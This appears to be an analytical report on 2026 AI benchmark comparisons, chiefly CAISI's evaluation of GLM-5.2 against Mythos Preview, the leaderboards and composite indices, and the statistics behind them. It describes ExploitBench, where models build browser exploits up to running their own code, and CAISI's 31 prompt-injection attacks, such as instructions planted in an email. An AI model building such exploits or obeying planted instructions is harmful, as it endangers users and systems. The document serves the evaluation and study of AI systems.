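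Refusals don't seem to explain GLM-5.2's low security scores either. When CAISI checked ten ExploitBench tasks for refusals, GLM-5.2 never refused.

### The nine results

The table gives CAISI's scores in percent, each with its published standard error. The last column combines the two errors, assuming the runs are independent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview's lead | Standard error of the lead |
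|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building attacks from known flaws | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 57.2 ± 1.1 | +35.8 | 1.4 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Difficult security contest problems | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 65.6 ± 2.8 | +26.3 | 4.0 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | +38.4 | 5.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | +14.3 | 2.4 |
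| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 83.0 ± 2.7 | +8.5 | 4.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 | +1.5 | 2.7 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 99.5 ± 0.5 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 97.7 ± 1.0 | +2.2 | 1.7 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.0 ± 3.5 | −2.8 | 3.6 |

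The first four leads are each more than five times their standard error. The FrontierScience lead is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but much less certain. On CTF-Archive, which has 285 problems, the percentages correspond to 187 solved by Mythos Preview and 112 by GLM-5.2.

On the last four benchmarks, the two models' scores are too close to show which is better. The gap on GPQA Diamond is three questions out of 198, and both models score near the maximum in mathematics. A reader who saw only these four results could reasonably conclude that GLM-5.2 had caught up.

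On both security benchmarks, GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8, the Claude model it had beaten at finding IDORs in Semgrep's June test. It scored 21.4% against Opus 4.8's 38.1% on ExploitBench, and 39.3% against 48.4% on CTF-Archive. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the CTF-Archive problems, about five points more than Mythos Preview, although chance could explain that difference.

### ExploitBench

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) argue that existing security benchmarks stop too early because they count a crash as a successful exploit. Their benchmark uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can.

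A program awards up to 16 flags per flaw, with no language model as judge. AppSec Adventures' *ExploitBench* (2026) groups them into five tiers:

1. The model makes V8 run the faulty code.
2. It triggers the flaw.
3. It turns the flaw into a basic tool for attacking V8, called a primitive.
4. It gains the power to read and write memory wherever it likes.
5. It runs code of its own choosing, which gives it control of the program.

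CAISI scores a model by the share of all available flags it captured. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, an average of about nine flags per flaw, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, an average of between three and four.

The published standard errors of about one point look too small. They are consistent with counting every flag, over three attempts at each flaw, as an independent result. But the flags aren't independent, because a model that can't trigger a flaw will miss most of the other flags too. The most cautious alternative treats each of the 41 flaws as a single all-or-nothing result, which raises the standard error of the lead from 1.4 points to about 10. Mythos Preview's lead of 35.8 points would still be more than three times that.

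Other runs give similar scores. In May, the benchmark's public leaderboard listed Mythos Preview at 9.90 flags out of 16 (61.9%) with a feature called AutoNudge, and 9.55 without it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes the nudges as occasional hints. Anthropic had worked with the benchmark's researchers to measure its model, so an independent run was useful. CAISI ran its own version of the test, also with AutoNudge, and got a score almost five percentage points lower. For GLM-5.2, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 24%, slightly more than in the earlier report.

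### GLM-5.2's one lead

SMT 2025 has 58 problems based on the Stanford Math Tournament, a contest for high school students. GLM-5.2 leads by 2.8 points, which is less than two problems. The standard error of the lead is

√(1.0² + 3.5²) ≈ 3.6 points

so the lead is smaller than its own standard error. Two equally good models would finish at least this far apart more than four times in ten.

CAISI gives a standard error of 3.5 points for Mythos Preview's score of 95%, but that score on 58 problems should have a standard error of at most about 2.9 points. CAISI may have scored Mythos Preview on fewer problems, since 38 correct answers out of 40 would match both published numbers. GLM-5.2's figures are consistent with four attempts at each of the 58 problems, counted as 232 separate results. Because only 58 of the problems are distinct, the true uncertainty in GLM-5.2's score could be as high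 as 1.9 points.

The prompt matters more than either detail. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without Z.ai's recommended prompt. A drop of that size would have put it behind Mythos Preview here as well, unless Mythos Preview's score also depended on the prompt.

### Why CAISI relies on PortBench

Mythos Preview's largest lead is on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. A model must rewrite a command-line program from one programming language into another. The score is the highest share of hidden test cases that the new version passes.

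Because the tasks aren't public, developers have had no ordinary way to train on them or tune a model to them. In an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI (2026) found that it looked about as capable as the two-month-old Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, but performed more like the eight-month-old GPT-5 on CAISI's own tests. PortBench was one of the tests on which it fell behind.

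PortBench was also the private test behind CAISI's disagreement with Z.ai about GLM-5.2's coding. Opus 4.6 had scored 60% on it in the DeepSeek evaluation, compared with 41.7% for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that in other tests, too, GLM-5.2 does worse on benchmarks that are harder for a developer to target. It calls the model somewhat tuned to benchmarks, "but not excessively".

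A poor score on a private test doesn't prove that the public scores are inflated. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as GLM-5.2's 75% and 42%. PortBench may simply be harder, and so better at separating models that score similarly on an easier test.

Because PortBench is secret, outsiders can't check whether its tasks are fair or its hidden tests are correct. A sceptic could fairly point out that a US agency found US models far ahead on a test only the agency can run. But the evidence that GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview doesn't depend on PortBench. Mythos Preview leads on seven of the other eight benchmarks, including ExploitBench by 36 points and CTF-Archive by 26, and both of those are public.

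### From test scores to a single rating

To rank the models overall, CAISI used item response theory, a method from the design of school and psychological tests. Every model i has an ability θᵢ and every task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks (the nine in the table and six older ones). The method can compare models tested on different benchmarks because it accounts for how hard each benchmark was.

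CAISI expresses ability on a scale on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so

odds of model A / odds of model B = 10^((rating of A − rating of B) / 400)

For example, the DeepSeek evaluation rated V4 Pro at 800 points, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Suppose V4 Pro solves a certain task one time in ten, which is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. GPT-5.5 is rated 460 points higher, which multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14.1. Its odds are therefore 14.1 × 0.111, or 1.57, so its probability of solving the task is 1.57 / 2.57, or 61%.

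| Model | Rating | Chance on a task V4 Pro solves half the time | Chance on a task V4 Pro solves one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 50% | 10% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 | 76% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 | 93% | 61% |

By this method, GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI fitted a separate model to the security results and found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, both overall and in security, but significantly less capable in security than the strongest closed US models.

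Security tests by Britain's AISI gave a similar result. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 of 32, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. AISI and CAISI work together, so their results aren't fully independent, and AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models. Outside government, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks using its own method and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

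CAISI's rating relies on the assumption that one number can describe a model, but GLM-5.2 matches Mythos Preview in mathematics and scores about half as much on PortBench. A rating between those extremes describes neither kind of work well, and it would change if CAISI gave more weight to one of them. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI weighted all subjects equally, and all benchmarks equally within each subject.

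CAISI said in its DeepSeek evaluation that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than picking them by their results. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI replaced ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, with ExploitBench and didn't explain why. The change could affect the overall rating but not the individual scores.

### A US agency judging a Chinese model

CAISI has an official interest in the outcome of its comparison. Its duties, listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include assessing the AI systems of "adversaries" and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards.

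CAISI also has little protection from politicians. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's head. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, and contrasts CAISI's weak position with that of Britain's AISI. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months.

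In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. A letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026) urged the White House to let CAISI publish its research. The GLM-5.2 report appeared a few weeks later. In August, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) asked why CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the GLM-5.2 report doesn't cover. By October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

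Political control of this kind affects which results the public sees. The 2026 model evaluations on NIST's list of CAISI publications cover DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which are all Chinese. If CAISI found serious weaknesses in an American model this year, it has not published them on that list.

There is less reason to suspect the scores themselves. An administration hostile to Anthropic had no obvious motive to inflate Mythos Preview's results, and CAISI reported several findings in GLM-5.2's favour. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, such as planting instructions in an email, and none could hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent. GLM-5.2 also refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, although it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

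Z.ai doesn't appear to have answered the report publicly, but the figures it published with GLM-5.3 in August, summarised by baeke.info (2026), also show GLM-5.2 behind Mythos. It scored almost 54 points below Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. The gap may be wider than the one CAISI found because Mythos 5 is newer than the model CAISI tested.

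## GLM-5.2 on general leaderboards and human-vote rankings

GLM-5.2's best-known win outside security was on Design Arena, a site where the public votes on AI-generated designs. In June 2026, it took first place in one of the site's web page contests, ahead of Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 finished ahead of GLM-5.2 on most other general rankings that month. None of these rankings included a Mythos model, because Anthropic had not released one to the public.

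### How votes become ratings

On a voting site, two models get the same prompt and a voter picks the better result. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often model A beats model B:

share won by A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A model that leads by 100 points should win 64 times in 100, and one that leads by 400 should win 91. CAISI's ability rating uses the same scale, with tasks in place of opponents.

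In chess, a player's rating changes after each game by K × (result − expected result), where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and K sets how much a single game can change the rating. If K is 20, a player with a 64% chance of winning gains 7.2 points for a win and loses 12.8 for a defeat. A leaderboard with thousands of votes can instead calculate all the ratings at once, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most likely. Either method can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as both were compared with some of the same models.

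Only the gaps between ratings within a leaderboard matter, since adding 100 points to every model's rating wouldn't change any prediction. GLM-5.2's ratings of about 1360 on Design Arena and 1593 on a rival board in the same week therefore don't show that it did better on the second.

### First place on Design Arena

Design Arena announced on 20 June that GLM-5.2 led its ranking for single-turn web design in HTML, the basic language of web pages. Gizmochina reported a rating of around 1360, based on blind votes by the public. Accounts differ on how far behind Fable 5 was. gentic.news, in an AI-generated article, put it at 1350, only 10 points back, while another figure in circulation for the gap is 27 points. Taking the larger one:

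1 / (1 + 10^(−27/400)) = 0.54

GLM-5.2 should therefore win about 54 contests in 100 against Fable 5. A 10-point lead would mean 51 in 100.

GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 may rarely have been compared directly, because Anthropic shut off Fable 5 the day before GLM-5.2 reached its first users. Unless Design Arena had early access to GLM-5.2 or reused pages that Fable 5 had already made, the ranking depends on how each model did against others. If the lead rested only on direct comparisons, a 54% share would need about 660 votes to be two standard errors above an even split, and a 51.4% share would need about 4,800.

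The lead was also limited to website design. According to Design Arena's *How GLM-5.2 Beat Fable 5 at Website Design*, GLM-5.2 came second to Fable 5 in game development, data visualisation and 3D design, and fourth in interface components.

Some coverage exaggerated the upset. According to the summary of Udinmwen's TechRadar story, Fable 5 lost its dominance "after months at the top spot", but Fable 5 was 16 days old when the story came out. Design Arena had said that the Claude line had held the top places for months.

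### Why voters preferred GLM-5.2's pages

Design Arena took screenshots of 1,000 randomly chosen websites by GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 and grouped them by similarity. GLM-5.2 tended to reuse a few layouts, even for very different prompts. Fable 5's pages varied more, and exact templates were harder to find. Design Arena concluded that GLM-5.2 won because its templates were good and free of clichés such as the purple gradients of early AI designs.

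Voters judge one pair of pages at a time, so repeating a design doesn't lower GLM-5.2's ranking, though a customer who wanted twenty distinctive sites would notice the repetition. The ranking measures how good a typical page looks to somebody who hasn't seen the others, so a reliable template can rank above a more original design.

Design Arena's other explanation is that GLM-5.2's code works more often. In 21% of sessions, the model used ready-made libraries such as chart.js for charts or three.js for 3D graphics, and Design Arena credits these with raising its win rate by 6 percentage points. It also used Tailwind, a popular styling toolkit, in 91% of sessions, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8. These are correlations, so the libraries may not have caused the higher win rate. Requests for a dashboard or a 3D scene are more likely to produce a page that uses those libraries, and GLM-5.2's rivals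 may be worse at such requests.

GLM-5.2 cannot read images, so it did all this without seeing the result. Willison was impressed that it still ranked so highly on a front-end board. Browser Use (2026), which makes software for AI agents that use web browsers, paired GLM-5.2 with agents that could look at the finished site and send back corrections. Browser Use said building and checking a site this way cost less than $0.75.

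### Second place on Code Arena

Code Arena's front-end board covers similar work, but Fable 5 ranked first there. On 19 June, Arena (2026), the company that runs the board, listed Fable 5 at 1654 and GLM-5.2 at 1593, and a post under Arena's earlier name, LMArena, listed GLM-5.2 at 1595. A gap of 59 to 61 points means that Fable 5 should win 58 or 59 contests in 100. This lead is modest but larger than GLM-5.2's on Design Arena.

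In Design Arena's contest, models wrote a page in one go, while Code Arena also includes tasks in which the model works through several steps and uses tools. One of Arena's sample prompts, reproduced by Tabbit, is for a vinyl record pressing plant's website where visitors can follow a pressing run, switch between vinyl variants and reserve a numbered copy. The site must use React, a code library for interactive pages.

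The difference in tasks doesn't fully explain the different winners, because GLM-5.2 won for HTML on Design Arena but came fourth for HTML on Arena. It came second on Arena for React pages. The sites have different voters and prompts, which can account for differences of a few dozen points.

The Code Arena board had 391,241 votes across 90 models. Each vote compares two models, so the models averaged about 8,700 votes each, though one released that week would have had fewer.

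### The Intelligence Index

The best-known composite ranking, the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, does not use human votes, although one of its components uses Elo ratings. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1 on 16 June, with Fable 5 first at 60, Opus 4.8 at 56 and GPT-5.5 at 55. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), published the same day, gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51, seven points above the next open-weight models.

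The index is a weighted average of ten scores. The table shows how GLM-5.2's 51 comes about.

| Component | What it tests | Weight | GLM-5.2's score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office work | 20% | 1524 (Elo) | 10.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line jobs | 16% | 78% | 12.5 |
| τ³ Banking | Customer service | 14% | 27% | 3.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 12% | 40% | 4.8 |
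| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual knowledge | 8% | 25.1% | 2.0 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8% | 50% | 4.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 6% | 89% | 5.3 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 6% | 71% | 4.3 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 6% | 21% | 1.3 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Declining to answer instead of guessing wrongly | 4% | 71.9% | 2.9 |

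The first row requires an assumption about how to convert an Elo rating to a percentage. For another Elo-rated test, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. The same rule converts 1524 to 51.2%, and the ten components then add up to the published score of 51.0.

By this calculation, GDPval-AA accounts for about three of the nine points between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2. A buyer who doesn't need a model for office documents can therefore expect a somewhat smaller gap.

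Artificial Analysis ran these tests itself and got slightly lower scores for GLM-5.2 than Z.ai reported at launch: 78% on Terminal-Bench against Z.ai's 81.0% with the Terminus-2 harness, 89% on GPQA Diamond against 91.2%, and 40% on Humanity's Last Exam against 40.5%. Z.ai's scores on these tests seem a little high but broadly sound.

GLM-5.2 cost about $0.46 per task to run in the index, compared with $3.25 for Fable 5. It used 43,000 output tokens per task, up from 26,000 for GLM-5.1.

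Other composites rank the models in the same order. Vals AI, another testing company, gave Fable 5 75.14% on its own index, and Vals AI's *GLM 5.2* lists Z.ai's model at 65.02%, fifth of 30. GLM-5.2's rank on the individual tests in that average varied widely, from third of 14 models to 72nd of 122. Artificial Analysis later published six industry rankings, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reported, the day before GPT-5.6 was due, that Fable 5 led all six. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model on five. It did best in engineering, where it scored 53 points, two fewer than GPT-5.5.

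### Office work with AI judges

GDPval-AA tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, using a dataset OpenAI built. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives the example of a sound technician who needs a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and monitor labelled. The model can run commands and browse the web, and it submits finished files.

The results then go through blind pairwise comparisons, as on Design Arena, but AI models judge them. The first version used only Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Version 2, introduced in June, rotates among several leading models so that the ranking doesn't depend on a single judge.

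On 16 June, Fable 5 had 1818 points and GLM-5.2 had 1524. With a 294-point gap, the judges would be expected to prefer Fable 5's work 84% of the time, a far clearer result than on either web design board. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) implies that Fable 5's rating had fallen to 1747 by 24 July, and a figure of 1783 also circulates. Ratings can shift as new models join and the judges make more comparisons. Even at 1747, Fable 5 would be 223 points above GLM-5.2's June rating.

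GLM-5.2's tie with GPT-5.5 deserves more caution because the two announcements of 16 June give different scores for GPT-5.5. One puts it at 1514, ten points behind GLM-5.2, and the other at 1531, seven points ahead. Artificial Analysis calls the two models "effectively level".

Version 2 also sets human performance at 1000 points. Taken literally, GLM-5.2's score of 1524 means that its work would beat the human baseline 95 times in 100. That win rate reflects the AI judges' preferences at least as much as the quality of the work, and it doesn't measure how many jobs the model could do.

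### Did Z.ai train for the tests?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed GLM-5.2's results in June and suspected that the model owed some of its success on familiar benchmarks to training on similar tasks. He put it at about the level of Opus 4.7 on the usual benchmarks, but thought it did worse the harder a test was for a developer to target. On LiveBench, for example, it ranked between the older Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and it came 25th on Arena's board for text conversations, although many of the entries above it were variants of the same few models. He also believed that Z.ai had distilled Claude and that distillation leaves a model weaker on unusual tasks.

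Two other scores fit his reading. GLM-5.2 scored only 22.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and about half as much as Mythos Preview on PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark.

GLM-5.2 did better on other unusual tests. On WeirdML, which gives models odd machine-learning problems, it was the best open-weight model and 16th overall. Håvard Ihle, who runs the test, said GLM was improving faster than he had expected. The model also did better than expected on puzzles from Opus Magnum, a game about designing machines. Mowshowitz noted that it ranked first on PostTrainBench, the test of training smaller models, slightly ahead of Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 struggled on it. Z.ai's launch figures for that test had put Opus 4.8 about three points ahead of GLM-5.2.

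New tests are especially useful here because a developer cannot have trained on tasks that didn't exist yet. *How Good Are GLM5.2, Claude Fable 5, and Others* describes a June 2026 test of tool use. Fable 5 came first overall, with at least 50% on a single try. GLM-5.2 solved 45.6% of the tasks, the most of the four open-weight models, while the smallest solved 17.3%. If GLM-5.2's ability had come mainly from training on known benchmarks, it should have done much worse. The other three open-weight models were smaller Qwen models, though, so the test shows little about how GLM-5.2 compares with its closest open rivals.

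The two sets of results are compatible, because GLM-5.2 can be the best open-weight model on unseen tests and still trail the closed models by more on those tests than on well-known ones. Its scores suggest some tuning for the well-known tests, since it was three points behind Opus 4.7 on the Intelligence Index but 18 points behind the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. However, PortBench is a single test.

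Most of the June index was open to this kind of tuning. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that tests with private questions or answers made up 45% of version 4.3. Only two of those tests, AA-Omniscience and CritPt, were in version 4.1, with a combined weight of 18%.

### From Fable 5 to Mythos

The web design results probably hold for Mythos 5 too, because it shares an underlying model with Fable 5 and a request for a record company's website should rarely trigger safeguards against hacking or biological weapons. GLM-5.2's lead on Design Arena is therefore fair evidence that it could match Mythos 5 at making a single attractive HTML page.

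Fable 5's score on the Intelligence Index partly reflects answers from Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis first tested Fable 5 on 9 June, Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its place, mostly science questions. Mythos 5 might therefore score somewhat higher than 60, which would widen the gap with GLM-5.2. Fable 5's launch score of 64.9 came from an older version of the index, so it is not comparable with GLM-5.2's 51.

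How a benchmark scores refusals can change which model ranks higher. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the blocked questions, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. GLM-5.2 easily outscores Fable 5 under the second method, but only because Fable 5's safeguards blocked some of the questions.

None of this applies directly to the older Mythos Preview, and none of these rankings measures security skills.

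### GLM-5.2's position since June

Newer models have overtaken both Fable 5 and GLM-5.2. On 24 July, Opus 5 reached 61 on the Intelligence Index, one point above Fable 5, and Kimi K3 replaced GLM-5.2 as the leading open-weight model with 57. SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on 18 August, level with Kimi K3. Fable 5 also had 60 in July, but the July and August scores may not be comparable. Kimi K3's score had risen three points in under a month, probably because Artificial Analysis had changed the index.

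GLM-5.2 has no score on the current index, version 5. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2の知能、性能、料金の分析*, the Japanese edition of the company's page on the model, marks it as deprecated and recommends GLM-5.3. By late November, GLM-5.2 was not in the top 15 on GDPval-AA. Opus 5.5 led that board with 1866 points, and the highest-rated open-weight DeepSeek model had 1746. Artificial Analysis now fixes the scale by setting one DeepSeek model at 1600, so these ratings aren't comparable with GLM-5.2's 1524 from June.

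## Why the tests rank the models differently

Fugu Ultra scored 82.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the set of 89 command-line tasks. That is 7.5 points above the score Sakana AI lists for Opus 4.8, one of Fugu Ultra's own workers (74.6%), but 2.9 points below the score Z.ai lists for Opus (85%). Both companies name the same harness, Terminus-2.

### Two scores for Opus 4.8 in one harness

The 74.6% score first appeared in the test report that Anthropic published with Opus 4.8 in May. It came from the leaderboard of Harbor, which maintains the benchmark's official rankings. Opus ran at high reasoning effort, with five attempts at each task and a fixed time limit. Anthropic warned that such limits put a slowly served model at a disadvantage, because it completes fewer steps before time runs out.

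Z.ai's notes in *GLM-5.2-FP8* give a four-hour time limit per job. If Opus had the same limit, the extra time probably explains much of the gap. But Z.ai may not have run Opus at all. In that row, Z.ai's own models have scores with a decimal place (81.0 and 63.5), while every rival's score is a whole number, which suggests that Z.ai copied the rivals' rounded scores from elsewhere. If so, nobody outside Z.ai can tell what time limit applied to Opus's score of 85.

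Anthropic's own scores for Opus 4.8 allow a cleaner comparison because the model was the same. Less than two weeks after releasing it, Anthropic published a second score, 82.7%, again at high effort and with five attempts per job. It had replaced Terminus-2 with mini-SWE-agent and run the jobs on different cloud machines. These changes raised the score by 8.1 points, or about seven jobs. Anthropic found that at one effort setting, Terminus-2 ran out of time 2.7 times as often as mini-SWE-agent because of how it waits for commands to finish.

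| Source of the score | Harness | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | Each company's own coding tool | 69.7 | 57.3 |
| Vals AI | Terminus-2 | 71.9 | 76.4 |
| Anthropic in May, and Sakana AI | Terminus-2 | 74.6 | 78.2 |
| Z.ai | "Best reported harness" | 78.9 | 83.4 |
| Anthropic in June | mini-SWE-agent | 82.7 | 83 |
| Z.ai | Terminus-2 | 85 | 84 |

GPT-5.5 leads in four of the six rows, but in the first it trails by twelve points.

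Even the hardware can affect a model's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* found a 6-point gap between the best- and worst-equipped set-ups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the benchmark. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to reset the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts than version 3.0.

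Reported scores can also differ for the same model in the same harness. GPT-5.5 scored 57.3% in OpenAI's Codex when Vals AI ran it, while Anthropic lists 83.4%. Epoch AI points out that some harnesses set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways that a tester can't correct or even see. That may partly explain the 26-point difference, but neither Vals AI nor Anthropic gives enough detail to check.

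With only 89 jobs, the test doesn't clearly separate Fugu Ultra from Opus, whichever of Opus's two scores is used. Fugu Ultra is 7.5 points ahead of one, with a standard error of about 6.1 points, and 2.9 points behind the other, with a standard error of about 5.6 points.

Scores from different versions of the benchmark also can't be compared directly, because the tasks and limits differ. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Mythos Preview scored 82% on that version, almost exactly what Fugu Ultra scored on 2.1, but this doesn't show that the two models perform equally well. Anthropic's June table has no score for Mythos Preview on version 2.1.

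### When one tester runs everything

Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists scores for dozens of models the company tested itself in Terminus-2. The table compares these scores with those developers had published. The published score for GPT-5.5 is the one Anthropic listed for Codex.

| Model | Score published by a developer | Vals AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 84.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 | 76.4 |
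| Opus 4.8 | 82.7 | 71.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0 | 67.8 |

Both columns rank the models in the same order, but Fable 5's lead over GLM-5.2 grows from 3.3 points in the developers' scores, where the two look nearly equal, to 12.7 in the other column. If we treat the 89 jobs as a random sample, the 12.7-point lead is about twice its standard error of roughly 6.5 points.

Vals AI's time limit may explain part of GLM-5.2's lower score. GLM-5.2 took almost 14 minutes per job on average, compared with about eight and a half for Fable 5. A buyer who is happy to leave a job running overnight might reasonably prefer Z.ai's four-hour version of the test.

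Vals AI's list, which doesn't include Fugu, also shows that a one-place lead can mean very little. Kimi K3 is one place above Fable 5, with 80.90% to 80.52%. The published percentages are consistent with three attempts at each of the 89 jobs, which would mean Kimi K3 had one more success than Fable 5 in 267 attempts each.

### GPQA Diamond, where four questions change the order

On GPQA Diamond, the 198 science questions, two sets of scores disagree about which model is best.

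| Model | Developer's figure | CAISI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fugu Ultra | 95.5 | – |
| Mythos Preview | 94.6 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 93.6 | 90.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.2 | 91.4 |

The developers' figures put Mythos Preview a point ahead of GPT-5.5. CAISI has GPT-5.5 ahead by 2.6 points. GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 2.4 points in the first column and leads it by half a point in the second. (Sakana AI's table has a third figure for Opus 4.8, 92.0%. Sakana AI says it took all the rival scores on this test from the developers, but Anthropic had reported 93.6%, averaged over 25 runs.)

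CAISI's result for GPT-5.5 corresponds to 189 correct answers, the same number as Fugu Ultra's 95.5%. This is awkward for Sakana AI because GPT-5.5 is one of the models that Fugu Ultra calls, and when CAISI tested it alone, it did as well as the whole system.

Both testers used the same 198 questions, so differences in their scores for the same model must come from randomness in the model's answers and any differences in prompts, reasoning effort and token limits. These moved Mythos Preview's score by about three questions, GPT-5.5's by about four and Opus 4.8's by about five, which is enough to reorder all the models at the top of the table.

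The same changes would hardly matter on a harder test. Suppose two models each answer 198 questions, and the stronger one always makes half as many mistakes as the weaker one, a large improvement.

| Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 20 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 94% | 97% | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

As scores approach 100%, the gap between two models' scores shrinks faster than the standard error, which also shrinks. When both models get most of the questions right, you can tell which is better only from the few that one gets right and the other misses.

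Faulty questions make this worse. A model that scores 95% on GPQA Diamond gets about ten questions wrong. If three of those questions had ambiguous wording or a mistaken answer key, nearly a third of its errors would have nothing to do with science, and a better model might still be marked wrong on them. Newer models do sometimes score lower on this test, as when Anthropic reported 94.2% for Opus 4.7 and 93.6% for its successor.

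CAISI's high school mathematics tests had a similar problem. GLM-5.2 outscored Mythos Preview on only one of them, SMT 2025, and the lead was smaller than its standard error.

### A different judge

Scores can differ even more when a language model grades long answers. OpenRouter tested Fusion on DRACO, a set of 100 research questions, and measured 58.8% for Opus 4.8 working alone. Anthropic reports 80.4% for the same model on DRACO. OpenRouter's best combination of models scored 69.0%, about ten points above OpenRouter's figure for Opus 4.8 and eleven below Anthropic's.

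Anthropic used Opus 4.6 as the judge because the one DRACO's creators used is no longer available. It also graded only the final report instead of everything the model had written. Anthropic notes that in the creators' own tests, changing the judge moved scores by 10 to 25 points but left the systems in the same order. A strict judge therefore mostly doesn't affect the ranking if it grades every system, but mixing scores from different judges can distort it.

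### How often a weaker system comes first somewhere

A company that runs many tests has many chances to come first. Suppose a weaker system has a 10% chance of leading on any one test, and there are 11 tests, as many as Sakana AI has in its main table. If the tests are independent, the chance that the weaker system leads on none of them is 0.9¹¹, or 31%. The chance of at least one lead is therefore

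1 − 0.9¹¹ = 0.69

so in about two cases out of three, the weaker system's developer would have something to put in a headline.

Real tests aren't independent. Two coding benchmarks may draw on similar projects, and a helpful prompt can raise a system's score on several tests. A system that leads on one test is then more likely to lead on others, and the chance that it leads on at least one falls. The table shows how much this chance falls, assuming that the score gaps follow a normal distribution and every pair of tests has the same correlation (a measure that is 0 when two results are unrelated and 1 when they always move together).

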